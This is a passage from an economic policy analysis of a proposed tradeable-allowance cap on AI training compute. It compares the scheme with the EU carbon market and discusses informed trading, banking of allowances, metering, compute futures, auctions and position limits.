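American law offers precedents for preventing such leaks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), staff, committee members and consultants of self-regulatory organisations, such as futures exchanges, may not trade on important non-public information that they get through their work. American law also forbids trading on stolen government information, a ban that Kumar says is known as the "Eddie Murphy Rule" after the actor's role in the film *Trading Places*. Independent AI evaluators would need a similar rule of their own, since they are neither exchanges nor government departments.

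Secrecy could also hinder safety. If an evaluator found a way to disable the safeguards on several companies' models, it would want to warn all those companies immediately. Under a risk-weighted scheme, they could infer from the warning that multipliers were about to rise, and trade on that information.

### What a purchase tells rivals

Christoph's allowances would be in units of training compute, so an order for 100 of them would suggest that a run was coming and roughly how big it would be.

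Suppose a developer starts about two frontier runs a year, so rivals put the chance that it will start one next month at about 17%. Suppose it also always makes a large purchase of allowances the month before a run, and does so in only 5% of other months, perhaps to build up a reserve. After seeing a large purchase, rivals should raise their estimate to 80%. They might then bring forward their own runs, or charge more for any allowances the developer still needed.

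The developer could hide the timing by buying the same number of allowances every month. But it would have to tie up money for months and know well in advance how many allowances it needed.

A developer could also buy anonymously through a broker. An anonymous buyer in the EU market could be any of thousands of companies, but in a market of five developers, each rival knows that it isn't the buyer and has only four candidates left. If two of those have just started training runs, the rival can probably rule them out too. The broker could also leak the plan. In a case against the brokerage EOX Holdings, described on LexBlog, the CFTC alleged that a broker had passed on confidential information about customers and used it to trade.

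Large buyers have sometimes kept their plans secret for long enough to buy before prices rose. In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop through private deals with several grain companies. The companies didn't know how much the others were selling, and wheat prices rose steeply once the total became clear. But the grain companies could get wheat from thousands of farmers, and they weren't competing with the Soviet Union. If AI developers were the only ones allowed to hold compute allowances, every seller would be a rival of the buyer and would learn about the purchase immediately.

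A developer might therefore avoid trading as much as it could. It could buy more allowances at auction than it needed and keep the rest, or rent computing from a company that already had allowances. Either would leave fewer trades for others to learn from.

### Accurate prices or early warning

When companies trade in separate places, the prices they see become less reliable. Cantillon and Slechten found that in the first phase of the EU system, the same allowance sold at different prices on different venues. They concluded that this put small, industrial and less connected companies at a disadvantage.

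An inaccurate price would also distort the reward for safety under Christoph's scheme. In the earlier example, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 saves 70 allowances on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If each allowance is worth $1 million but the last public trade was at $800,000, the improvement appears to save $56 million instead of $70 million. A developer might then reject safety work that costs $60 million, even though it would save $70 million.

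Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) point out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that no market has perfectly accurate prices. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out, so nobody would try. This is a good argument for letting outsiders profit from research. A fund that counts chip deliveries to forecast demand for allowances would stop if it couldn't make money from doing so. It is a weaker argument for letting developers trade on their plans, since they would make those plans anyway. If developers always knew more than the fund, their trading could even drive it out of the market.

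If developers had to hold allowances before starting a run, a regulator that could see their orders would learn early who was preparing to train a model and on what scale. The regulator would need only a register of who held the allowances, not an accurate price. The register would also include private deals, so the regulator could still see a developer that stayed off the exchange to hide from its rivals.

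A developer could still delay the regulator's warning if the register showed only deliveries, as the EU's does. It could agree in January to buy allowances and take delivery in June, the day before its training run. Unless the developer also had to report the agreement, the regulator would get one day's notice.

For a cap meant to improve safety, early warning probably matters more than an accurate price, because a wrong price wastes money without letting anyone exceed the cap. But the regulator's register would contain some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Publishing it immediately would show every developer's purchases to its rivals and drive more developers away from the market. Publishing it after three years, as the EU does, would protect developers' plans but let them keep trading against people who knew less.

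### When the EU pattern would return

In the EU, heavy buying by operators tended to come before price rises. Borri and colleagues' model can explain this only if the price reacts slowly to informed firms' trades. The pattern could be stronger in a compute market if large developers kept their plans secret while many smaller companies and banks traded alongside them. The price would then adjust slowly to the developers' purchases, which would reflect more important information than any EU operator's.

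The pattern would probably be weaker if only a few developers traded, because rivals would notice a large order and raise their prices straight away, so prices would change less afterwards. It would also be weak if developers got nearly all their allowances at auction, or if their purchases only covered past use that anyone could estimate.

The pattern could even reverse, with heavy buying followed by a price fall. A developer that urgently needs allowances for a run might push their price from €50 million to €60 million, and the price might drop back to €52 million once the developer has enough. The same could happen if developers bought large reserves in case a run failed, then sold them when it went well.

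Researchers would have trouble telling these cases apart. If only developers could trade, every purchase outside the auctions would be another developer's sale, so their combined net purchases would always be zero. Researchers would have to follow each developer separately, and each would perhaps do only one or two large runs a year. Even the EU data, which cover thousands of operators, are inconclusive from 2013 onward.

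## What changes because compute is physical capacity and not carbon?

An EU cement maker can use an allowance the same day it buys it, because it already has a kiln. An AI developer that buys a compute allowance also needs spare chips in a data centre with enough power, and it may not have them. This need for hardware, and the speed at which hardware and algorithms improve, would affect a compute allowance market in ways that data from the EU registry can't show.

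### The allowance, the chip and the chip-hour

Under a compute cap, a developer would have to track compute allowances, chips and chip-hours separately. An allowance is an entry in a register, which a company can keep for years if the rules permit banking. A chip also lasts for years but falls behind newer models. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and an unused one can't be saved for later.

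*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats computing capacity reserved in advance as a good that can't be stored and becomes obsolete on a known timetable. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the time between chip generations at 18 to 24 months. But older chips don't always get cheaper to rent. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, up from $2.69 one month earlier. The H100 was four years old by then, but companies were renting older chips because they couldn't get enough newer ones.

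A developer needs both a chip and an allowance to compute, so the price of each depends on which is scarcer. In the earlier example, developers would use 200 units of compute without a cap, and the regulator issues 100 allowances. If developers use *q* units in total, one more unit is worth €(100 − *q*/2) million, which is €50 million when *q* is 100. For simplicity, the example leaves out electricity and other running costs.

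Suppose there are 100 allowances but the developers' chips can do only 90 units of computing. Ten allowances are then useless, and holders trying to sell them undercut each other until the price is zero. The last unit of computing is worth €55 million, all of which goes to the chips' owner as rent. Now suppose the chips can do 110 units. Ten units of capacity are idle, and chip owners undercut each other until the rent is zero. The 22% increase in chip capacity has raised the price of an allowance from zero to €50 million.

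Real prices would not jump quite so sharply. If companies could bank allowances and expected them to cost €50 million next year, they might pay €45 million now, even if nobody needed them yet. If the cap covered only training, idle chips could switch to inference. If a unit of computing was worth €50 million in training and €30 million in inference, chip owners would still get €30 million, and an allowance would cost the remaining €20 million.

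As long as chips were scarcer than allowances, and companies expected that to continue, hardly anyone would buy allowances. The register would show widespread inactivity, as in the EU, but access costs would not be the cause.

### A banked allowance grows more powerful

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a factory emits it this year or in two years, so an operator that banks an allowance only postpones the harm. A developer that banks a compute allowance, however, could train a better model later with the same number of FLOPs, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train.

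If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer that banks an allowance for 10²⁶ FLOP for two years can then use it to do work that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. With the nine-month doubling time cited in the compute-thresholds article, or about 2.5-fold a year, the figure would be 6.3 × 10²⁶. These figures may not include all the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

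Banking would therefore increase the total capability a cap permits. Suppose a regulator issues allowances for 10²⁷ FLOP each year and algorithms improve threefold a year. In the table, one unit of work is what 10²⁷ FLOP can do with first-year algorithms.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use all their allowances each year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| They bank half in years 1 and 2, then use everything | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18 | 20 |

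Both rows use the same number of allowances. In a carbon market the two totals would be equal. Here banking raises the total by more than half and doubles the work done in the third year, which is when a regulator would worry most about dangerous models.

Developers might not want to wait, though. A developer that banked its allowances for two years would release its model two years later, and its rivals' algorithms would also have improved by then. If developers value being early as much as their spending suggests, most would use their allowances quickly and bank only a reserve. A developer too far behind to compete this year would have more reason to save up for one very large training run.

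Even without banking, the first row of the table rises ninefold in two years under a constant cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes hardware, which turns money into operations, from algorithms, which turn operations into performance. Under a cap on FLOP, developers with cheaper hardware would still need allowances for any extra operations, but better algorithms can improve performance without using more operations.

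A regulator could compensate for improving algorithms by issuing fewer allowances each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the regulator would have to cut 1,000 allowances to 333 after one year and 111 after two to keep the amount of effective training constant. By comparison, the EU cap fell by about 2% a year between 2013 and 2020. The regulator would also have to know how fast algorithms were improving. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for efficiency, a better guide to risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure.

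The cap itself might speed up gains in efficiency, because an allowance price gives developers a reason to find methods that need fewer FLOP, just as a carbon price gives firms a reason to find methods that need less fuel. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips under American export rules and developed methods that let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. This is only one company, and it might have found the same methods anyway. Bornstein and Bedi would welcome more such discoveries because they want AI to use less energy. But the discoveries would work against Plan A, which is meant to delay superintelligence, and against Christoph's aim of limiting high-stakes training, because developers could train more capable models under the same cap.

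### Setting a cap on something that triples

The EU can set its caps years ahead because emissions usually change by only a few per cent a year. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

The table shows how soon a cap set 50% above today's level would start to restrict use. The last column shows a company's use two years ago as a share of its current needs.

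| Growth in use | Cap starts to bind after | Use two years ago, as a share of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 20 years | 96% |
| Twofold a year | 7 months | 25% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 months | 16% |
| Threefold a year | 4 months | 11% |
| Fourfold a year | 3½ months | 6% |

These are the dates when the rate of use would pass the cap. If the cap limited the total for a calendar year, companies with 2.5-fold growth would use it up after a little over 11 months, because they would have used relatively little in the spring. The same number of allowances would cover only 37% of what companies wanted to use the next year. If they could bank allowances, they would expect this shortage and start paying for allowances to save in the first year. Without banking, the price would be low for most of the first year and extremely high in the next.

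The EU's pilot phase had the opposite problem. Governments handed out allowances for 2005 to 2007 before verified emissions figures existed, and they issued a few per cent too many. Even this small surplus drove the price to almost zero, because nobody could save the allowances for 2008.

As the last deadline of such a phase approaches, an allowance is worth roughly the probability of a shortage multiplied by the cost of being short. If being one allowance short costs €60 and traders see a 10% chance that the whole market will run out, the price is about €6. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the price is six cents. The price in the pilot phase followed this pattern. It halved in April 2006 and was down to a few cents by the end of 2007, while futures for 2008 allowances cost more than €20.

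At 2.5-fold growth, demand for compute would absorb a surplus of 4% in about two weeks. A regulator could therefore issue slightly too many allowances without much harm. Its larger problem would be forecasting. Suppose it sets a cap three years ahead and expects use to grow 2.5-fold a year, or 15.6-fold in total. If use only doubles each year, it grows eightfold, and nearly half the allowances are surplus. If use triples each year, it grows 27-fold, and the allowances cover 58% of it. A modest error in the growth rate would be enough to produce either a collapse like that of 2007 or a severe shortage. (A regulator that wanted to stop growth altogether could ignore the forecast, but then it would be imposing the shortage deliberately.)

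Demand for chips doesn't always grow smoothly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late 2026, after years when companies had bought every advanced chip they could get. A regulator that had just set a generous cap because it expected further growth might have ended up with a surplus of allowances.

Growth would also change what free allocation does. Bornstein and Bedi describe the practice of grandfathering, in which a company's free allowances are

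*A* = γ × *H*,

where *H* is its use in some earlier period and γ is a fraction below one. EU manufacturers whose output hardly changes can cover most of their emissions with allowances based on old figures, which is one reason why so many can stay out of the market. If compute use grew 2.5-fold a year, use from two years ago would cover 16% of a developer's needs, or about 14% with γ at 0.9. A developer growing fourfold would get even less, while one growing by half each year would cover 40%. Nobody could sit out the year on such an allocation, except by computing far less than planned. The faster-growing developers would have to buy from the slower ones.

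The result reverses if allocations follow use closely and arrive early. Suppose a compute regulator issued new allowances shortly before the deadline for covering the previous year's use, as the EU used to, and gave each company as many as it had used that year. Each company could surrender its whole new allocation immediately, and do the same every year. It would never need to trade, however fast it grew. Such a scheme would not limit total use, but one that kept free allocation close to the previous year's use would also leave companies with little need to trade.

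### Counting is easier than labelling

An operator in the EU carbon market gets a verified figure for its annual emissions only once a year, by the end of March, whereas a cloud provider bills by the GPU-hour and so knows how many chips each customer used yesterday.

Multiplying chip time by the chips' rated speed gives the correct number of FLOP only if every chip runs at that speed the whole time.

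Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, argue that rated speeds are a poor guide to what chips deliver, since chips overheat, break down and wait for data from other chips. At a site in Shanghai with ten servers of five different types, billed use came to about 78% of rated capacity over a month. For one AMD chip, the MI300X, their own measure of performance and one based on the manufacturer's data differed by 74%. Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit of compute, so they have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives. But Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* reports supporting research by the data company Silicon Data, which found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38%.

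These differences would matter if allowances were measured in units such as H100-hours, with a fixed conversion rate for every other chip. Developers would look for chips that did more work than their conversion rate implied. If a chip counted as one H100 but did the work of 1.3, a developer could get 30% more computing from each allowance. Measuring allowances in FLOP would avoid this, but the regulator would have to check how many operations the chips had performed, not just how long they were switched on.

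Establishing what the computing was for is even harder. A regulator that capped training but not inference would have to tell them apart, and the same chips do both. To make synthetic training data, a developer runs a finished model and saves its answers, which looks the same as serving customers while the chips are producing the answers. Reinforcement learning combines inference, in which a model attempts many problems, with training, which then adjusts the model's weights according to how well it did.

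Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as that run, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) describes how, as larger training runs brought diminishing returns, companies had begun to get better results from "reasoning" systems, which use more compute on each answer. He warns that laws based on training compute could miss much of the progress. A cap on the main training run would have the same gap, and would give developers another reason to shift compute away from that run.

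Developers could have a strong incentive to relabel training as inference. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would need about 694,000 hours for 10²⁴ FLOP. Those hours would cost $1.9 million at the price for completed rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If an allowance for 10²⁴ FLOP cost another $1 million, a developer that relabeled its training would save about a third of the combined bill.

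A developer could also hide a training run in its inference compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer prompts, and a tenth of that would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Metering would weaken the patterns seen in the EU market, but labelling compute as training or inference could strengthen them. A developer with daily meter readings would know its shortfall long before the deadline, unlike the Chinese power companies that had to wait for the government's allocation plan. If the regulator published total use every month, traders would also avoid surprises like the one in April 2006. But if auditors ruled in March that a tenth of a developer's inference had been training, the developer would suddenly need 100 more allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP each. In a market of 1,000 allowances, that would be a very large late purchase.

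### An allowance without a chip to use it on

An EU allowance is equally useful in Spain and in Poland, but the CFTC notes that compute prices can vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract, because a chip-hour in one place is not a good substitute for one in another. Thousands of chips can train a model together only if fast connections link them, so a developer can't assemble a large run from a few spare chips in every city.

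Suppose a developer buys allowances for 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to use them within 30 days. It needs about 96,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If it has only 10,000 to spare, the run will take almost ten months. Adding more chips might take just as long, since someone would also have to find a building and electricity for them.

This would matter most if developers needed allowances before they started a run. In a given month, perhaps only two of five developers would have a large group of chips ready for a new run, and only those two would have a pressing reason to buy. The market would be even thinner than if all five were buying. If developers instead surrendered allowances after the year ended, the computing would already be done, and any developer that was short, wherever it was, could use an allowance immediately.

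Trade rules can also limit how many chips a developer can get, regardless of how many allowances it buys. Caputo explains that the Biden administration's export rule, before its withdrawal, limited most countries to 50,000 advanced GPUs a year unless their companies met demanding security requirements. A developer in such a country could have bought unlimited allowances, but even with all 50,000 GPUs, it would have needed about two months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

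Computing can also move abroad more easily than cement production. EU governments give free allowances partly to prevent carbon leakage, in which a carbon price drives production to countries with laxer rules. A cement maker would need years to build a kiln elsewhere, but an AI developer could rent chips in an existing foreign data centre, if export rules and its own security staff allowed it. Developers could therefore easily escape a cap that applied only to data centres in one country, until the foreign centres filled up. Applying the cap to a developer's computing in every country would make it harder to escape, but also harder to check.

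### The markets in compute itself

Some of what an allowance market would need may already be in development. *AI compute has a governance problem* (Gupta) counts three regulated exchanges with plans for compute futures. CME Group, which runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, announced its plan with Silicon Data on 12 May 2026. Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, is working on one with the start-up Ornn, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. Architect is preparing a third contract, and Li and colleagues list a fourth plan, by Nodal Exchange. The CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect contracts use different price benchmarks, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026).

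CME's contracts would track the rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, so an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000 at a rent of $2.74 an hour. A developer that rents 10,000 H100s could buy 10,000 contracts for a given month. If the rent rose by 50 cents an hour, the developer would pay $3.65 million more for its chips and receive the same amount from the contracts, which would settle in cash without any chips changing hands.

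CME planned to launch GPU futures on 5 October but missed that date (Dina 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that approval would not come in time. The CFTC had asked for public comments by 20 October (Baker Botts 2026, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*) and received more than 100 (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

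### Would compute futures reveal the price of an allowance?

The rental prices behind these contracts are still imprecise. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes reported $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals from specialised cloud companies, but a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The two figures cover different providers and dates, so some gap is expected, but 29% is more than three times the average April price rise that Borri and colleagues found for carbon. Rents for different chips can also move in opposite directions. In the last week of November, the B200's rent rose 4.7% while the newer B300's fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

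Some indices omit the largest deals. Transformer explains that the index behind Architect's contract uses rentals from independent cloud companies and can't include the biggest AI companies' secret agreements. An index can also be wrong about the deals it includes, because a provider could report a high price for its chips while secretly giving the same customer a discount on storage, a former trader told Transformer.

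Even a perfect rental index would be a poor guide to the price of allowances, because the two prices can move in opposite directions. In the example with chips for 110 units and allowances for 100, the rent was zero and an allowance cost €50 million. If the regulator issued 20 more allowances, chips would become scarcer than allowances, so the rent would rise to €45 million and the allowance price would fall to zero. A developer that had bought compute futures to hedge against higher costs could therefore lose money on them when the regulator tightened the cap, just as it had to start paying for allowances.

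Rents could still help a regulator tell whether the cap or the supply of chips was limiting use. If rents fell close to the cost of electricity and upkeep while demand for AI stayed strong, the cap was probably holding back use. If they stayed high under a cap on all computing, chips were probably the tighter limit. Prices for future rentals could help the regulator judge when that would change. Silicon Data already publishes such prices for up to 36 months ahead, according to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

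According to the same article, the usual pricing rule for futures doesn't work for compute because nobody can store it. Banking links today's carbon price to the expected future price, but a trader who expects chip-hours to cost more next year can't keep this year's. Compute allowances would be like carbon allowances in this respect, as long as companies could bank them. They would also be identical to one another, and a register would show who held them. The CFTC's concerns that compute may not yet be standardised or interchangeable enough for a futures market therefore wouldn't apply to allowances. Its concerns about dominant companies and too little trading would remain.

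### Would the same traders deal in allowances?

Banks and funds that traded compute futures would already have staff who follow AI demand, accounts with clearing firms, and some customers among the developers. They could probably start trading allowances sooner than firms with no experience of AI. But the compute futures would not give them any allowances to sell. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to pay out in cash, and a developer can't surrender cash in place of an allowance. During the April rush in the EU, banks sell allowances that they hold in their own accounts. An allowance market for AI would need rules that let banks hold and sell allowances in the same way, and futures that deliver allowances.

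Cloud companies might be better intermediaries. A cloud company that held both chips and allowances could sell them together, so its customers would never have an allowance they couldn't use. This would suit small developers especially well. But the largest cloud companies also train their own models or have invested in companies that do, so many customers would be buying from a rival.

Control over chips could also let a company influence the allowance price. Transformer describes how the energy trader Enron helped engineer electricity shortages in California to raise prices. A shortage of chips would instead lower the price of allowances. In the example with chips for 110 units, a cloud company that switched off 20 units of capacity would make chips scarcer than allowances. It could then buy allowances for very little and switch its chips back on, which would raise the allowance price again.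 Banking would make this less profitable, because other holders would keep their allowances if they expected the shortage of chips to be brief. But the regulator would need to monitor idle chips as well as trades, which carbon regulators have never had to do.

### Which EU patterns would weaken and which would strengthen

Several of these effects depend on the scheme's rules. Fast growth would push companies into the market if their free allocations were based on old usage figures, but could keep them out if allocations kept pace with use. Better algorithms would be a problem for a cap on capability but not for a cap on energy. The table gives the likely direction of each effect for a scheme that limits capability, lets companies bank allowances and gives out some for free according to past use.

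| Effect | Physical difference | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens inactivity | Use grows several-fold in two years | Old allocations would cover little of what companies need |
| Weakens late buying | Meters run all year | Companies would know their shortfalls well before the deadline |
| Strengthens inactivity | Chips may be scarcer than allowances | Few companies would need to buy, and sellers would earn little |
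| Strengthens late buying | The same chips do training and inference | An audit could leave a company short just before the deadline |
| Strengthens informed trading | Only owners know how many chips are about to come into use | Their purchases could come before a rise in demand |
| New problem | Algorithms improve | Banked allowances would do more work each year |
| New problem | Growth is hard to forecast | A cap set three years ahead could be far too loose or far too tight |
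| New problem | Computing needs both a chip and an allowance | The allowance price could swing with chip supply, and chip owners could influence it |
| New problem | Chips stay put but computing jobs can move | Some buyers couldn't use their allowances, and others could avoid needing any |

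## Which rules would reduce the predicted problems?

The rush before the surrender deadline should be the easiest of these problems to fix, because the regulator chooses the date. Other rules could help small firms trade, give developers a seller that isn't a rival, or stop banked allowances from growing more powerful. Several of these rules have been used in existing markets, but most of those markets have far more buyers than a market for frontier compute would.

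### Staggered deadlines

Borri and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if the EU divided operators into equal-sized groups, each with its own surrender date.

| Surrender dates | Premium | Demand left until the deadline | Extra paid by late buyers each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.8% | – | €237 million |
| Two | 4.3% (down 36%) | Up 25% | €185 million (down 22%) |
| Four | 2.8% (down 58%) | Up 53% | €140 million (down 41%) |

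The cap stays the same in all three cases. With four dates, the premium falls by 58%. Banks have to supply only about a quarter of the late buyers at a time, which would cut the premium by about 75% if firms behaved as before, but a lower premium makes waiting cheaper, so more firms wait. The reduction could be larger in practice, because the model has only half as much trading in April as the registry records.

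The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- Buying for one deadline ends before buying for the next begins.
- Banks start each deadline with fresh capacity to supply allowances.
- Nobody trades between deadlines, for instance by buying around one date to sell at another, and banks' funding at one date doesn't affect the next.
- Firms still have as long as before to buy early.

The second assumption is doubtful if the dates are close together, since Borri and colleagues suggest that banks rebuild their stocks slowly. Three months might be long enough for that, but one month might not. The third assumption may be too pessimistic, because a factory with a July deadline could sell its allowances to one with an April deadline and replace them later, which would lower the April premium further. If news about scarcity caused most of the April price rise, changing the surrender dates would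 do little.

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxide permits, put facilities on two overlapping compliance cycles with different end dates. Holland and Moore (2008), in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?*, showed that in a competitive market this doesn't change the outcome, because traders can profit from any price gap until it closes. That doesn't contradict Borri and colleagues, because the premium they describe exists only because trading is costly. RECLAIM is evidence that a regulator can run a market with two compliance dates, but it doesn't establish that this makes allowances cheaper.

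The assumptions behind staggered deadlines fail with five developers. If only developers can trade, no intermediaries can bring fresh capacity. Spreading five developers over four dates would leave three of them alone on theirs, so if one of those dates were in March, everyone would know who had to buy then. Suppose that developer is ten allowances short, each allowance is worth €50 million to its rivals, and missing the deadline would cost it €80 million per allowance. If only one rival has any to spare, it can charge almost €80 million each, or nearly €300 million more in total than the allowances are worth to it. Rivals would also have good reason to keep their spares because their own years would still be under way, whereas with a common deadline they would at least know by then how many they had left over.

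Staggered dates would also bring little benefit, since a large developer can spread its purchases over the year without a rule. They would suit a scheme with hundreds of small users, which Bornstein and Bedi's might become, because each group sharing a date would still contain many buyers.

### Surrendering every month, or before every run

A developer that uses 1,200 allowances a year could surrender 100 each month, so it would never be a whole year behind. Chip meters would make this practical, and audits could be monthly too. If a developer labelled enough training as inference to end the year 100 allowances short, an audit after the first month would find a gap of about eight.

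Developers would have to pay sooner, though. A developer that needed €500 million of allowances would buy them an average of five and a half months earlier than if it could wait until the end of the year. If its cost of capital were eight percentage points above the rate reflected in allowance prices, buying earlier would cost it about €18 million. Paperwork would matter more for small firms. If each purchase took €500 of staff time, twelve a year would cost €6,000, so a regulator might let small firms keep surrendering allowances once a year.

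American fuel regulation offers a partial precedent. Refiners must meet a yearly renewable fuel quota by submitting tradeable credits, known as RINs, to the Environmental Protection Agency. EPA (2019) proposed quarterly compliance as part of a plan to deter price manipulation. But the final rule left it out, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Finalizes E15 Expansion, Scaled Back RIN Market Reforms*, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

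If developers had to surrender allowances before each training run, the regulator would have little reason to let them do so in instalments. Instalments would be meant to keep a few missing allowances from delaying the start of a run. For a four-month run that needs 100 allowances, a developer might surrender 25 at the start of each month. But after three months it would have spent most of the money for the run, and a seller who knew it still needed 25 allowances could charge a great deal for them. A careful developer would therefore get all 100 before it started. The EU collects allowances only after the emissions have happened, so its carbon market provides no evidence on how instalments would work during a run.

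### Regular auctions and automatic purchases

In a market with five developers, the most useful seller is one that doesn't compete with them, such as the regulator. If the regulator auctioned allowances every month, developers could cover their routine needs without asking a rival, and the auctions would produce a public price.

The regulator shouldn't sell too many allowances in advance. Biais and colleagues show in their model that a government should issue as many allowances each period as firms must surrender in that period. If it issues them earlier, somebody has to finance them until firms need them, which is hardest for firms with little capital. Biais and colleagues find that the EU roughly follows this advice. The argument for gradual sales is probably even stronger for fast-growing AI developers.

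The regulator could also hold back a tenth of the year's allowances and auction them after the final meter readings but before the surrender deadline. A developer that had used more compute than it planned could then buy from the regulator instead of a rival. But if this last auction were too large, developers might put off buying until then.

When an auction has few bidders, they can keep the price low by asking for fewer allowances than they want. The EU's auctions charge every winner the same price. Suppose the regulator sells ten allowances this way to two developers that each want all ten and value them at €50 million apiece. If both bid for all ten at full value, the price is €50 million. If each bids for only five, both get everything they bid for, and the price falls to the minimum that the regulator accepts. They don't need to discuss this, because a developer that asked for a sixth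 allowance would push the price of all six back up to €50 million. A minimum price of €40 million would limit their savings to €10 million per allowance, but to set it the regulator would have to know roughly what allowances were worth.

The EU has auctioned a large share of its allowances since 2013, so auctioning works at scale. But a few bidders, mostly acting for others, buy nearly all the auctioned allowances. Auctions alone would therefore not bring small firms into a compute market.

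A public agency, or the cloud provider that rents small firms their chips, could instead buy their allowances every month and add the cost to their bill unless they opted out. A firm that used 24 allowances a year would get two a month at the auction price. The agency or provider could also sell any leftover allowances, which matters because firms with a surplus are the most likely not to trade in the EU market.

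Based on Borri and colleagues' model, this could help late buyers about as much as staggered deadlines. Halving access costs lowers the premium by 21% but late buyers' payments by 38%, because firms also buy fewer allowances late. The model doesn't cover how to halve access costs, and the EU has not tried automatic purchases. The provider would also have to bear the loss if a customer went bankrupt before paying. And a cloud company that trains its own models would learn more about its customers' plans than it does now.

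### Admitting banks, and limiting what anyone can hold

EU operators trade mostly with intermediaries, not with each other, and they have many to choose from. According to Borri and colleagues, 635 companies used intermediary-type accounts in the first nine months of 2022, down from 1,453 in 2009. Biais and colleagues found that emitters hold enough allowances and futures, taken together, to cover two years of emissions on average. Financial institutions sell emitters the futures and hold allowances so that they can deliver them when the futures come due.

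A bank could likewise agree a year ahead to supply an AI developer with allowances for a planned run, and rivals who noticed the bank buying wouldn't know which customer it was for. But a small market might not attract many banks. If developers and banks traded 500 allowances a year at €50 million each and banks earned 0.1% of the value, the banks would share €25 million a year, enough to pay for a few trading desks. If a few banks held all the spare allowances, developers could find them as hard to bargain with as a few rivals.

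A bank might also buy up allowances and wait to sell until a developer was desperate. American refiners had similar worries about RINs. In 2019 EPA proposed to bar certain parties from buying credits that had been separated from the fuel, and to limit how long companies without a quota could hold them. Argus Media's *EPA finalizes E15 rule with limited RIN changes* reported that Monroe Energy, a refiner owned by Delta Air Lines, wanted firm position limits and a 30-day limit on holding credits. EPA (2019) adopted only public disclosure of large holdings and more data collection. It had "yet to see data-based evidence" of manipulation, as quoted in Transport Topics' *EPA Issues Rule to Create Transparency, Prevent Manipulation of RINs Market*. So the RIN market doesn't show whether position limits would have worked.

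A position limit would have to balance the risk that one bank corners the market against the risk that a large buyer reveals its need by approaching many banks. If the regulator issued 1,000 compute allowances and let each bank hold 3% of them, ten banks together could hold 300, but no bank could hold more than 30, which is too few to corner the market alone. However, a developer that suddenly needed 150 allowances would have to approach at least five banks, and other traders might find out.

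Limits on developers' holdings are harder to set. After studying the carbon markets of California and Quebec, EPA chose 3% as the level at which a RIN holding looked larger than a normal business needed. That limit would be far too low for a developer that uses 28% of all compute. Even a 25% ceiling would force it to use less compute. A regulator might want that, to stop one developer from collecting everyone's allowances for a single very large run. A 35% ceiling would leave all five developers free to grow a little, but it wouldn't prevent hoarding. A developer that held 28% and needed only 20% could have most of the spare allowances in the market.

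It would make more sense to limit the surplus. Suppose each developer may hold 20% more allowances than it plans to use in the next year. One that plans to use 250 may hold 300, a surplus of 50. But only the developer knows its plans. If it claims it will use 300, it may hold 360, a real surplus of 110. The regulator could compare the plan with actual use a year later and set a lower limit for developers that had exaggerated, although a cancelled run would look much the same as a false plan.

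Companies could also get around a ceiling by spreading allowances among subsidiaries or partners. EPA now makes companies name affiliates that hold RINs, according to Transport Topics. A compute regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether a cloud company and a developer it has invested in count as one holder.

### Discounting banked allowances

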